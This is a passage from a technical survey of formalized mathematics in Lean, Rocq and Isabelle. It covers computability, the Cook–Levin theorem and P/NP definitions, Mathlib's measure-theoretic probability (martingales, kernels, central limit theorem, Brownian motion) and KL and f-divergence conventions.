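To discuss programs that work on lists or on other programs, Carneiro needed codes for those types too, and an unsuitable code can make a theorem false. If halting machines had even codes and all others odd codes, a program could solve the halting problem by checking whether a code is even. Carneiro therefore fixed one code for each way of building a type, and Lean automatically derives the code for, say, a list of pairs. He also required that decoding a number and re-encoding the result be primitive recursive, that is, possible without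 unbounded search. This condition still allows the even–odd code, since any code that uses every number exactly once satisfies it. Readers of a theorem about a new type therefore still have to check how that type is coded.

All functions in Lean terminate, so Carneiro also needed a way to represent computations that may not. He represented each one by the proposition that it halts and a function that takes a proof of that proposition and returns the result. A user who has proved that a program halts can then run it.

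His main theorems are that a universal partial recursive function exists and that the halting problem is undecidable. Both are in Mathlib, so their grade is "in a central library". Mathlib also contains a Turing machine that simulates any given partial recursive function. Its first version had infinitely many states, which a Turing machine may not have. The commit *feat(computability/tm_to_partrec): prove finiteness* added a proof that finitely many are enough.

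The Rocq library of undecidability proofs (2020) covers many other problems. To show that a problem $P$ is undecidable, contributors define a function $f$ such that a machine $x$ halts exactly when $f(x)$ is a yes-instance of $P$. A decider for $P$ would then decide halting. They don't have to prove separately that $f$ is computable, because it is a Rocq function. They also don't need to assume a universal function, because the result is a reduction.

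Some of these problems have since been formalized in Lean. DescriptiveComplexity, a stand-alone package by Pierre Senellart, contains proofs that Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle about matching strings, is undecidable, and that no program can decide whether a first-order sentence is true in some finite structure. It connects these results to Mathlib's definition of a recursively enumerable set. The synthetic approach remains "in another system only".

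Duve and Roth added oracles to Carneiro's definition. An oracle supplies the values of some function $f$, even an uncomputable one, and two functions have the same Turing degree if each is computable with the other as an oracle. The Lean code in their article covers Turing degrees and their least upper bounds, so both are formalized at least in a stand-alone package. The code also defines the jump of $f$, which should be the halting problem for programs with oracle $f$ and therefore harder than $f$. But it defines the jump as the partial function that runs program $n$ on input $n$ and returns the result, which a program with oracle $f$ can compute by simulation. Only the domain of this function, the set of $n$ for which the run halts, is undecidable with oracle $f$, so a theorem that the jump is harder than $f$ has to be about the domain.

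### Why running time is hard to formalize

A function in Lean has a value for each input but no running time. By the principle of function extensionality, two functions that return the same value on every input are equal. Merge sort and a much slower sorting method are therefore the same function, and since equal objects share all their properties, "takes at most $n^2$ steps" cannot be a property of a function. Mauricio Collares and Mirek Olšák gave this explanation when Xue (2025) asked on the Lean forum, in *cook levin, np completeness of SAT*, how to prove a time bound for a Lean program.

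The user has to represent resource use in some other way. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a lightweight method for the computer science library of that name. Each program returns a count along with its result, and the user writes a "tick" beside each operation to be counted. When one program runs after another, their counts are added. If each comparison has a tick, the count for merge sort on a list of length $n$ is at most $n\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$.

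Barrett and colleagues point out two limitations. Lean does not check whether the ticks are in the right places, so if the user forgot the tick in merge sort, Lean would accept a proof that sorting takes no time. The method also cannot show that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain amount of time, because it describes only the program being analyzed.

For results about all algorithms, the user needs a machine model with a step count. Even simple facts then take some work. Suppose that one machine takes at most $t_1(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$ and a second takes at most $t_2(n)$. To bound the time for running them in sequence, one must know how long the first machine's output can be. CSLib has a lemma for single-tape machines that bounds this length by $\max(1,n)+t_1(n)$, since a machine writes at most one symbol per step. The total is therefore at most

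$$t_1(n) + t_2\bigl(\max(1,n)+t_1(n)\bigr),$$

provided that $t_2$ never decreases, because the output may also be shorter than the bound. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are polynomials, so is the total.

The way data is encoded as numbers matters more in complexity theory than in computability theory. Carneiro warns that the numbers his encoding assigns to lists grow super-exponentially with the length of the list. This growth doesn't affect whether a program halts, but it would make time bounds stated in terms of these numbers nearly meaningless.

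One can also define polynomial time without a machine. In Xue's thread, the user Palalansoukî proposed using Bellantoni and Cook's construction rules, in the style of Mathlib's partial recursive functions. Each function has "normal" and "safe" arguments. Recursion may run only over a normal argument, and later steps may use the value computed so far only as a safe argument. The length of one recursion therefore cannot depend on the result of another, since such dependence would allow exponential growth. Complexitylib, a stand-alone Lean package, contains a proof of Cobham's theorem that a function algebra of this general kind produces exactly the functions that Turing machines compute in polynomial time.

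### The Cook–Levin theorem

A problem is in P if a Turing machine can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. It is in NP if a polynomial-time machine can check a proposed solution of polynomial length. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. It is in NP because an assignment can be checked in polynomial time. The Cook–Levin theorem states that SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time.

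The textbook proof of the Cook–Levin theorem turns the run of a checking machine into a formula. Its variables record which symbol each tape cell holds at each step, and its clauses state that the run starts correctly, that each step follows the machine's rules and that the machine accepts. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some proposed solution passes the check. On paper, one sentence is enough to claim that a machine can write down this formula in polynomial time, but in a proof assistant someone has to build that machine, or an equivalent program, and bound its running time.

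Four machine-checked proofs are known:

| Proof | System | Date | Basis for the definition of NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gäher and Kunze | Rocq (then Coq) | 2021 | call-by-value lambda calculus |
| Balbach | Isabelle | 2023 | Turing machines |
| DescriptiveComplexity | Lean | by September 2026 | second-order logic |
| Complexitylib | Lean | by October 2026 | multi-tape Turing machines |

Balbach's proof uses two-tape machines that are oblivious, meaning that the position of each head at each step depends only on the length of the input, so the formula does not have to record where the heads are. In January 2026 Lean users disagreed about which proof to follow. Martin Dvořák preferred Balbach's. Jakub Nowak thought the Rocq framework might be better for proving further results, but Marcin Pilipczuk thought its unusual model would put many people off.

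Other NP-completeness proofs in Isabelle assume part of the argument. The poly-reductions project covers all of Karp's 21 NP-complete problems, with running times, but assumes that SAT is NP-hard. Thiemann and Schmidinger proved a problem about ordering multisets NP-complete without showing that their reduction runs in polynomial time. *Multitape Turing Machine Substrate* (Salamon and Wehar, 2026) added nondeterministic machines with any number of tapes to the AFP in July 2026.

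Dvořák predicted in November 2025 that the theorem would be "a huge undertaking" in Lean. Within a year two stand-alone packages contained it, both written with the help of AI systems, so its grade rose from "in another system only" to "in a stand-alone package".

DescriptiveComplexity avoids step counting by defining classes through logic. A problem is in NP if its yes-instances are those that satisfy a sentence of the form "there are relations such that …", where the rest of the sentence is a first-order condition. For example, a graph is 3-colourable if there are three sets of vertices such that every vertex is in exactly one of them and no edge joins two vertices in the same set. Reductions are also formulas, so nobody has to prove that they run in polynomial time. Once SAT was proved NP-complete, Senellart proved the same for the rest of Karp's 21 problems by composing reductions.

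This method does not measure running time, so it cannot express the time hierarchy theorem, which says that machines with sufficiently more time can solve more problems. A reader must also either accept the logical definition of NP or rely on a theorem that links it to machines. The package proves unconditionally that a problem is in NP under its definition exactly when it reduces to the question of whether a nondeterministic polynomial-time machine accepts. The link to the usual definition, in which inputs are strings and a machine checks certificates, depends on a hypothesis: a result from outside the package.

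Complexitylib uses concrete machines throughout. Besides the time hierarchy theorem, it contains Savitch's theorem, which shows that nondeterminism adds nothing to polynomial space, and the PCP theorem, which shows that solutions to NP problems have proofs a randomized checker can test by reading a constant number of bits. It has only a conditional proof that NL (nondeterministic logarithmic space) is closed under complement, while DescriptiveComplexity has a full proof for its own definition of NL.

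### P and NP in Mathlib and CSLib

A June 2026 copy of Mathlib's documentation contains a definition of "computable in polynomial time". The definition uses machines with finitely many stacks instead of tapes and counts each executed program statement as one step. A statement can push and pop several times, but the number is bounded, so the count is right up to a constant factor. The only function proved polynomial-time computable in that file is the identity function. Searches found no definition of P or NP in Mathlib.

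CSLib is meant to fill this gap. Barrett and colleagues want it to be for computer science what Mathlib is for mathematics, and *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes it as a fast-growing centralised library. Its contents count as "in a stand-alone package". In January 2026 Shreyas Srinivas called complexity theory "almost non-existent" in CSLib. By May the library had single-tape machines, a definition of polynomial-time computability and a proof that the composition of two polynomial-time computable functions is also polynomial-time computable, under the condition on $t_2$ above. By October it also had multi-tape machines with measures of time and space. Complexitylib's documentation reports a proof that its own P matches polynomial time on these machines. No definition of NP turned up in CSLib.

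Bailey (2025) proposed in *Complexity Theory in CSLib* that CSLib take over complexity theory. He had written definitions of P and NP for Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated conjectures so that it could include the P versus NP problem. Stating an open problem gives little evidence that its definitions are right, and one of his reasons for the move was that proving known relations between complexity classes would test them.

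For now, a Lean user who needs NP must choose between packages with different definitions. *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, a package on Kolmogorov complexity, has its own set of machines and classes. In the autumn of 2026, Complexitylib used a release candidate of Lean 4.35, while the newest release of DescriptiveComplexity required 4.36, so a project could not import both without modifying at least one.

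## Measure-theoretic probability, up to 2026

Mathlib covers most of what Lean users need for probability, so they rarely have to choose between rival packages. It has contained the strong law of large numbers since 2022, and by June 2026 it also had the central limit theorem. Isabelle had several of the same results years earlier.

### Why a learning bound needs measure theory

If $Z$ is the set of labelled examples, a sample of size $m$ is a single point $(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ of the product space $Z^m$. A PAC bound limits the probability of the set of points on which the algorithm does badly. Measure theory treats probability as a function on sets. A probability measure $D$ on $Z$ gives each event a number between 0 and 1, gives $Z$ itself 1, and adds up correctly over countably many disjoint events. For independent examples, the product measure $D^m$ satisfies

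$$D^m(A_1\times\dots\times A_m) = D(A_1)\cdots D(A_m).$$

The events, also called measurable sets, form a σ-algebra, a collection of sets that contains the whole space and is closed under complements and countable unions. If $Z$ is finite, every set can be measurable. This fails on the real line even for ordinary length, because the axiom of choice yields subsets of $[0,1]$ that cannot be given a length that adds up correctly and stays the same when the set is shifted. A function is measurable if, for every measurable set, the inputs it sends into that set form a measurable set. The loss must be measurable for events such as "the loss is below 3" to have a probability and for the expected loss to be an integral.

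Learning theory runs into this problem when it considers all hypotheses at once. A uniform bound concerns the samples on which at least one hypothesis has a large gap between empirical and true risk:

$$\Bigl\{S : \sup_{h\in H}|L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\Bigr\} = \bigcup_{h\in H}\{S : |L_S(h)-L_D(h)|>\varepsilon\}.$$

If $H$ is countable, this is a countable union of events and therefore an event. But a spam filter that flags emails with a score above $t$ gives a different hypothesis for each real number $t$, and an uncountable union of events need not be an event. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, found that Mathlib's results on the measurability of suprema covered only countable families. They added the case in which the parameters have a countable dense subset and each function value varies continuously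 with the parameter, so the supremum over the dense subset equals the supremum over all parameters. The spam filter does not meet this condition, because its decision on an email jumps from 1 to 0 as $t$ passes the score, so it needs a separate argument that rational thresholds are enough.

Lean accepts statements about the probability of a nonmeasurable set because a measure in Mathlib assigns a value to every set. For a nonmeasurable set, this value is the infimum of the measures of the measurable sets that contain it. If the set of bad samples has measure at most $\delta$, then some event of probability at most $\delta$ contains them all. A theorem that the set of good samples has measure at least $1-\delta$ guarantees much less, since a nonmeasurable set and its complement can both have measure 1. A formal definition of PAC learning is therefore safer if it bounds the probability of failure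 rather than the probability of success.

### Random variables and samples in Lean

The Lean community's *Basic probability in Mathlib*, a guide for users, explains the notation for the basic concepts. With a finite product measure added, a short file looks like this:

```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory ProbabilityTheory

variable {Ω : Type*} [MeasurableSpace Ω]
  {P : Measure Ω} [IsProbabilityMeasure P]
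  {X : Ω → ℝ} (hX : Measurable X)

#check P {ω | X ω ≤ 3}                   -- probability that X is at most 3
#check P[X]                              -- expectation of X
#check Measure.pi (fun _ : Fin 10 => P)  -- ten independent draws from P
```

The first `variable` line gives the type `Ω` a σ-algebra, and the second introduces a probability measure `P` on it. A random variable is a function from `Ω`, here to the real numbers, with a proof `hX` that it is measurable. Mathlib has no separate type for events, so the probability of an event is the measure of a set.

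The notation `P[X]` stands for the Bochner integral, which can give a false expected loss of zero. For losses with values in $[0,\infty]$, a user can avoid this with the Lebesgue integral, written `∫⁻`, which returns infinity when the expected loss is infinite. Mathlib has no short expectation notation for the Lebesgue integral.

`Fin 10` is the type of numbers from 0 to 9, so a sample of ten points can be represented as a function from `Fin 10` to `Ω`. `Measure.pi` is the finite product measure from Mathlib's *Indexed product measures*. Sonoda and colleagues represent samples this way. A sample can also be represented as a sequence of random variables on one space, with `iIndepFun X P` for their independence and `IdentDistrib` for their common distribution. Mathlib's central limit theorem uses this second form. To apply a theorem about one form to the other, a user has to show that the joint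 distribution of the first $n$ variables is the product measure.

### The earlier libraries

Isabelle's library had a product measure for infinitely many factors by October 2012, when Hölzl revised its measurability lemmas (*Infinite Product Measure*, 2012). Mathlib did not yet exist. *A formally verified proof of the Central Limit Theorem*, by Avigad, Hölzl and Serafin, describes how they extended Isabelle's analysis and probability libraries to prove that theorem. By 2022, HOL4 also had a general probability framework with laws of large numbers, while much of the work in Rocq was still limited to discrete or finite sample spaces.

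Johannes Hölzl later also contributed to Mathlib, where in 2019 he defined a σ-algebra on the set of all measures on a space. This makes it possible to define measurable functions whose values are measures. Mathlib made little use of the definition until Rémy Degenne developed the library's theory of Markov kernels.

### Conditional expectation and martingales

The conditional expectation of a random variable $Y$ is the best estimate of $Y$ from partial information. For a fair die, the expected value is 3 if the roll is known to be odd and 4 if it is known to be even, so the estimate is itself a random variable. In general, a smaller σ-algebra $m$ represents the information. The conditional expectation, written `P[Y | m]` in Lean, is a function measurable with respect to $m$ that has the same integral as $Y$ over every set in $m$.

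A filtration is an increasing sequence of σ-algebras $\mathcal F_0\subseteq\mathcal F_1\subseteq\dots$, where $\mathcal F_n$ contains the events that an observer can decide after $n$ steps. A process $M$ whose value at each step is known at that step is a martingale if

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{n+1}\mid\mathcal F_n]=M_n,$$

like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. It is a submartingale if the left side is at least $M_n$. Ying (2022), in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*, describes the first martingale theory in the library, including a new definition of conditional expectation for values in Banach spaces, which are complete normed vector spaces.

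Mathlib contains both versions of Doob's martingale convergence theorem. The first, added as the *a.e. martingale convergence theorem*, says that a submartingale converges almost everywhere, which means with probability 1, if the expectations of its absolute values have a common bound. The second, added later, says that under the stronger condition of uniform integrability it also converges in $L^1$, which means that the expected distance to the limit tends to 0. For example, suppose a gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. After $n$ tosses the wealth is $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ and otherwise 0. It converges to 0 almost everywhere, but its expectation is always 1, so it does not converge in $L^1$.

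Ying also reports a proof of Lévy's generalization of the Borel–Cantelli lemma. Suppose that each event $A_n$ is decided by step $n$. Then, almost everywhere, infinitely many of the events occur exactly when the sum of their conditional probabilities, each given the information from the previous step, is infinite. The lemma applies to dependent events, so it is useful in sequential prediction.

Isabelle also has a martingale theory. *A Formalization of Martingales in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) extends Isabelle's conditional expectation from real-valued functions to functions with values in a Banach space. It also allows σ-finite measures, whereas most of Mathlib's martingale lemmas required finite measures at the time. Probability measures are finite, so this difference does not affect learning bounds.

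The Lean community's guide describes a limitation in Mathlib's definition of a stopping time, a random time whose arrival an observer can recognize from the information available by then. For a process indexed by the natural numbers, a stopping time had to be a natural number. This excluded the usual convention that "the first time the gambler is ruined" is infinity if ruin never comes. The guide is undated and carries a warning that parts of it may be out of date, so the definition may have changed.

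### Markov kernels and infinite sequences

A Markov kernel from $X$ to $Y$ gives each point $x$ a probability measure $\kappa(x)$ on $Y$, such that $\kappa(x)(B)$ is a measurable function of $x$ for every event $B$. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, uses the weather as an example. The next day is good with probability 0.8 after a good day and 0.4 after a bad day.

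Composing the kernel with itself gives the forecast for two days ahead. If today is good, the day after tomorrow is good with probability $0.8\cdot 0.8+0.2\cdot 0.4=0.72$. The composition-product gives the joint distribution of tomorrow and the day after, in which both are good with probability 0.64. The disintegration theorem recovers a kernel from a joint distribution. If the second day is good, the first was good with probability $0.64/0.72$, or 8/9. Mathlib uses this theorem to define conditional distributions and Bayesian posteriors. The theorem's conditions on the spaces hold for countable discrete spaces and for the real numbers.

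Degenne reports about 10,000 lines on kernels and their disintegration. Mathlib also uses kernels to define concepts that most textbooks define separately. Two variables are independent with respect to a kernel if they are independent under almost every measure it returns. This is ordinary independence when the kernel is constant, and conditional independence when the kernel is a conditional distribution. Mathlib defines sub-Gaussian variables, which many concentration inequalities assume, in a similar way.

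Written proofs treat $(X\times Y)\times Z$ and $X\times(Y\times Z)$ as the same space, but in Lean they are different types, so the composition-product is associative only after a user inserts functions that convert one type into the other.

When each observation in a process can depend on all earlier ones, a kernel for each $n$ gives the distribution of the next observation given the first $n$. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem states that a starting distribution and such a sequence of kernels determine exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences. In sequential prediction, this means that a rule assigning probabilities to the next symbol determines a distribution over infinite sequences of symbols. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) presents a formal proof of the theorem.

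Nash (2024) asked about infinite products in *Product of infinitely-many probability measures* in September 2024, and Degenne replied that Mathlib did not have them yet. Mathlib added them in March 2025. Independent observations correspond to constant kernels, so Mathlib's *Infinite product of probability measures* uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem for sequences and then extends the result to any index set. The extension starts with events that restrict only finitely many coordinates, whose probabilities the finite products already determine. The main lemma shows that if a decreasing sequence of such events has an empty intersection, their probabilities tend to 0. Carathéodory's extension theorem then gives the full measure.

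PAC bounds for a fixed sample size do not need infinite product measures, and Sonoda and colleagues use only finite ones. But "the share of heads tends to one half" is an event about an infinite sequence of coin tosses, so no finite product measure can assign it a probability.

### Laws of large numbers and the central limit theorem

The Mathlib module *The strong law of large numbers* proves that the averages of independent, identically distributed, integrable random variables converge almost surely to their expectation. It follows Etemadi's proof, which needs only pairwise independence. The weak law concludes only that, for each $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that the average differs from the expectation by at least $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. Mathlib's *Convergence in measure* defines this weaker convergence.

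The strong law shows that the empirical risk of a fixed hypothesis converges to its true risk, but it does not justify trust in a hypothesis chosen from the same data. Suppose the inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and the label is always 1. An algorithm can return the rule that predicts 1 on the inputs in its sample and 0 elsewhere. This rule has an empirical risk of 0 for every sample size, but a true risk of 1. Learning theory therefore needs both laws that hold uniformly over the hypothesis class and bounds for a given sample size.

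The central limit theorem describes the size of the remaining error. If $X_0, X_1, \dots$ are independent and identically distributed with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $v$, then

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Bigl(\sum_{k<n}X_k-n\mu\Bigr)$$

converges in distribution to a normal variable with mean 0 and variance $v$. Convergence in distribution means that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges, and the portmanteau theorem in Mathlib's *Characterizations of weak convergence of finite measures and probability measures* gives several equivalent conditions.

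The proofs in Isabelle and Lean both use characteristic functions, $\varphi(t)=\mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$. For mean 0 and variance 1, independence makes the characteristic function of the scaled sum a power, and a Taylor expansion gives its limit:

$$\varphi\Bigl(\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\Bigr)^n=\Bigl(1-\frac{t^2}{2n}+o\Bigl(\frac1n\Bigr)\Bigr)^n\to e^{-t^2/2}.$$

This limit is the characteristic function of the standard normal distribution, so the distributions converge by Lévy's convergence theorem. The Lean proof of Lévy's theorem relies on Prokhorov's theorem, which shows that every sequence in a tight family of distributions has a convergent subsequence. A family is tight if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, a single compact set holds all but $\varepsilon$ of the probability of each member. Since a characteristic function determines its distribution, the convergent subsequences all have the same limit.

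Mathlib lacked most of these tools when Dekker asked about the central limit theorem in *Status of the Central limit theorem* (2023). Degenne called the missing theorem "one of the most embarrassing gaps in our probability library" and started a separate project to prove it. By April 2025 the contributors had a proof that assumed Prokhorov's theorem. That September, Miyahara Kō proved the direction of Prokhorov's theorem that they needed, except for two lemmas, and Lawrence Wu posted proofs of both by an AI system from the company Harmonic. With these, the project became sorry-free on 25 September 2025, and `#print axioms` listed only Lean's three standard axioms.

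A June 2026 copy of Mathlib's documentation includes the file *Central limit theorem*, which proves the theorem for real-valued variables. Coretto (2026), using a Mathlib snapshot from February, still had to assume a central limit theorem for one of the case studies in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*. The Isabelle version by Avigad and Serafin, in *The Central Limit Theorem*, divides by the standard deviation and so assumes it is positive. Mathlib's version does not divide by it and also covers variance 0, where the limit is the constant 0.

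The late arrival of the theorem did little to delay the formalization of learning theory. The theorem describes a limit, whereas a PAC bound has to hold for a particular sample size and so relies on concentration inequalities. In April 2025 Degenne knew of no formalization project that urgently needed the theorem.

### The Brownian motion project

Brownian motion is a random process in continuous time. It starts at 0, its paths are almost surely continuous, and its values at any finite set of times are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, where the covariance between times $s$ and $t$ is $\min(s,t)$. The definition leaves open whether such a process exists. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025), in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, constructed one in three steps:

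1. They defined the Gaussian distribution for each finite set of times and showed that these distributions are consistent, so that dropping a time from one set gives the distribution for the smaller set.
2. The Kolmogorov extension theorem combines them into one measure on all functions from $[0,\infty)$ to the real numbers. Each event in the product σ-algebra depends on at most countably many times, so "the path is continuous" is not yet an event.
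3. The Kolmogorov–Chentsov theorem replaces the process with one that has continuous paths and agrees with it almost surely at each time.

The third step requires a bound of the form $\mathbb{E}|X_s-X_t|^p\le M|s-t|^q$ with $q>1$. On a bounded interval, this bound gives paths that are Hölder continuous with any exponent $\gamma<(q-1)/p$, meaning that $|X_s-X_t|$ is at most a constant times $|s-t|^\gamma$. The fourth moment of a Gaussian increment is $3|s-t|^2$, so $p=4$ and $q=2$ give every exponent below 1/4. The moment of order $2k$ is proportional to $|s-t|^k$ and gives every exponent below $(k-1)/(2k)$, which approaches 1/2 as $k$ increases. Degenne and colleagues formalized the result for all exponents below 1/2.

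Degenne and Peter Pfaffelhuber first proved the extension theorem by themselves. They then invited volunteers and published a blueprint, which is a website that divides the proof into small lemmas and shows which are ready to formalize. The work exposed a small gap in the blueprint's proof and some wrong constants.

Proofs of learning bounds rarely involve Brownian motion, but they can use the general tools that the project added to Mathlib. These include set systems for constructing measures, results on independent processes, and `HasLaw X μ P`, which states that `X` is measurable, up to a set of probability 0, and has distribution `μ`. Previously, users had to supply measurability proofs repeatedly when calculating with distributions. Mathlib now uses `HasLaw` in its central limit theorem and the project's definition of a consistent family in its infinite products. In December 2025, the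 remaining code was still being transferred. The strong Markov property, by which Brownian motion starts afresh at a stopping time, and the proof that Brownian motion is a martingale were left for future work.

### Mathlib's probability tools by date

Mathlib changes daily, so the table gives a date for each entry, and the library may have gained more since then.

| Tool | Use in learning and prediction | Coverage | Evidence |
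|---|---|---|---|
| Integrals, dominated convergence | true risk as an expected loss | Mathlib | Coretto's snapshot, February 2026 |
| Finite product measures | samples of fixed size | Mathlib | Sonoda and colleagues, 2026 edition |
| Suprema over hypothesis classes | uniform bounds | Mathlib for countable classes; a stand-alone package for some uncountable ones | Sonoda and colleagues, 2026 edition |
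| Conditional expectation, martingales, Doob's theorems | sequential prediction | Mathlib | Ying, December 2022 |
| Markov kernels, conditional distributions | next observation given the past; posteriors | Mathlib | Degenne, October 2025 |
| Infinite products, Ionescu-Tulcea theorem | unlimited sequences of observations | Mathlib | Mathlib documentation, June 2026 |
| Strong law of large numbers | empirical risk of a fixed hypothesis | Mathlib | Mathlib commit, 2022 |
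| Central limit theorem | approximate error for large samples | Mathlib, for real-valued variables | *Central limit theorem*, June 2026 |
| Kolmogorov extension theorem, Brownian motion | processes in continuous time | stand-alone package, with transfer to Mathlib under way | Degenne and colleagues, December 2025 |
| Statistical theory | comparison of estimators | Mathlib for Bayes and minimax risk only | Coretto's snapshot, February 2026 |

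## Entropy, KL divergence and f-divergences, up to 2026

Mathlib covers less of information theory than of probability. It defines Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and includes a proof of its chain rule. Other standard theorems about KL divergence turned up only in stand-alone packages. Lean projects also use "entropy" to mean different things.

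### Two coins

The Shannon entropy of a distribution $P$ on a finite set measures how uncertain the outcome is:

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x).$$

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and dividing by $\log 2$ converts nats to bits. Let $P$ be a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Then $H(P)=\log 2\approx 0.693$ nats, or 1 bit, and $H(Q)\approx 0.325$ nats, or 0.469 bits.

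The KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For the two coins, $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\approx 0.511$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\approx 0.368$, so the order matters. KL is one of the f-divergences, $D_f(P,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f(P(x)/Q(x))$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(x)=x\log x$ gives KL, and taking $f(x)=|x-1|/2$ gives the total variation distance TV, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under $P$ and $Q$. For the coins, TV is 0.4.

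Most applications rely on four theorems:

- Chain rule: the divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence between their first parts plus the average divergence of the second part given the first. For two independent tosses, $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ doubles to 1.022.
- Data-processing inequality: passing both distributions through the same random process cannot increase the divergence. If a faulty sensor reverses each result with probability 1/4, $P$ stays fair, $Q$ becomes a coin with 70% heads, and $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ falls to 0.087.
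- Pinsker's inequality: $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)/2}$. For the coins, this bounds 0.4 by 0.505, or by 0.429 in the other order.
- Donsker–Varadhan formula: $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ is the supremum of $\mathbb{E}_P[g]-\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^g]$ over bounded measurable functions $g$. For the coins, $g=0$ on heads and $g=\log 9$ on tails attains it.

The chain rule and Pinsker's inequality bound from below how much data a test needs. Suppose someone guesses from $n$ tosses which of the two coins produced them. The two error probabilities sum to at least $1-\mathrm{TV}$, so a sum of 0.1 or less requires a TV of at least 0.9. By the chain rule, the divergence of $n$ tosses is $0.368n$, taking the coins in the order that makes it smaller. Pinsker's inequality then requires $\sqrt{0.368n/2}\ge 0.9$, which means at least five tosses.

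### What a formal definition has to settle

With a finite sum, every function is measurable and every expectation exists, so lemmas need no hypotheses about either. But a finite sum excludes Gaussian noise and real-valued parameters. The general definition uses the Radon–Nikodym derivative $d\mu/d\nu$, the density of $\mu$ relative to $\nu$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\nu)=\int\log\frac{d\mu}{d\nu}\,d\mu.$$

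This generality complicates the chain rule. If Markov kernels $\kappa$ and $\eta$ give the second part of each distribution, the textbook version averages $\mathrm{KL}(\kappa(x),\eta(x))$ over $x$, and this function of $x$ is not always measurable. Degenne replaces the average with the divergence between two joint distributions that share the first part $\mu$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\otimes\kappa,\nu\otimes\eta)=\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\nu)+\mathrm{KL}(\mu\otimes\kappa,\mu\otimes\eta).$$

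This version holds on all measurable spaces. For the Rényi divergences, a related family, the two definitions of the conditional term give different values, and only the second satisfies a form of the chain rule.

Another decision concerns absolute continuity. A measure $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\nu$ if every event with $\nu$-probability 0 also has $\mu$-probability 0. Let $R$ be a coin that always lands heads. The fair coin $P$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $R$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P,R)=\infty$. In the other order, $\mathrm{KL}(R,P)=\log 2$. Luccioli explains this difference in terms of evidence in *Formalizing information theory in Lean 4* (2024). If the coin is $P$, a single tail rules out $R$, but if it is $R$, no number of heads rules out $P$.

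Lean projects treat the infinite case in three ways, which affects what is true without side conditions:

| Convention | Value of $\mathrm{KL}(P,R)$ | Never negative | Zero only if equal | Data processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extended values, as in Mathlib | $\infty$ | yes | yes | yes |
| real-valued sum with Lean's usual division and logarithm | −0.347 | no | no | no |
| infinite values replaced with 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |

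The second row describes the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* file of the Lean project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture. Lean sets $x/0=0$ and $\log 0=0$, so the term for tails, which should be infinite, is zero, and the sum equals the term for heads, $0.5\log 0.5$. The usual lemmas are true for this sum only if the user also assumes absolute continuity.

*An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) follows the third convention. Mutual information is the KL divergence of a joint distribution from the product of its two marginals. If $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $Y=X$, this divergence is infinite, and the convention gives $X$ and $Y$ zero mutual information, as if they were independent. But the first binary digit of $X$ shares one bit with $Y$, so processing $X$ increases the mutual information. The problem does not arise in the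 paper's theorems because they use information only for variables that are uniform on a finite set, and the paper includes a Lean proof that the divergence is then finite.

Mathlib's `klDiv` takes values in $[0,\infty]$. According to the documentation of *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, it is infinite if absolute continuity fails or if the logarithm of the density is not integrable. Its values are nonnegative by definition, since the conversion into $[0,\infty]$ turns negative numbers into 0. Gibbs' inequality, that KL divergence is nonnegative, is therefore proved in a separate lemma about the value before conversion.

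The definition also covers finite measures whose total mass is not 1, by adding $\nu(X)-\mu(X)$ to the integral, where $X$ is the whole space. If $\mu$ is half of a probability measure $\nu$, the integral is −0.347 and the corrected value is 0.153. With the correction, KL is the f-divergence for $x\log x+1-x$. According to Mathlib's documentation, the library uses this function because, among those that give the same result for probability measures, only this one has both value 0 and slope 0 at $x=1$, which keeps the divergence nonnegative for other finite measures.

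Extended values are inconvenient when a proof needs ordinary subtraction, because the user has to convert the divergence to a real number, which turns $\infty$ into 0. If $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\nu$ and both have the same mass, the converted divergence equals the integral even when the logarithm is not integrable, because the conversion and the integral then both default to 0.

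For a general f-divergence, the part of $\mu$ that lies outside the support of $\nu$ needs its own term:

$$D_f(\mu,\nu)=\int f\!\left(\frac{d\mu}{d\nu}\right)d\nu+f'(\infty)\,\mu_{\perp\nu}(X).$$

Here $\mu_{\perp\nu}(X)$ is the mass of the part of $\mu$ that is singular with respect to $\nu$, and $f'(\infty)$ is the limiting slope of $f$ at infinity. This slope is infinite for KL but 1/2 for total variation, so $P$ and $R$ have a finite total variation distance of $1/4+1/2\cdot 1/2=1/2$.

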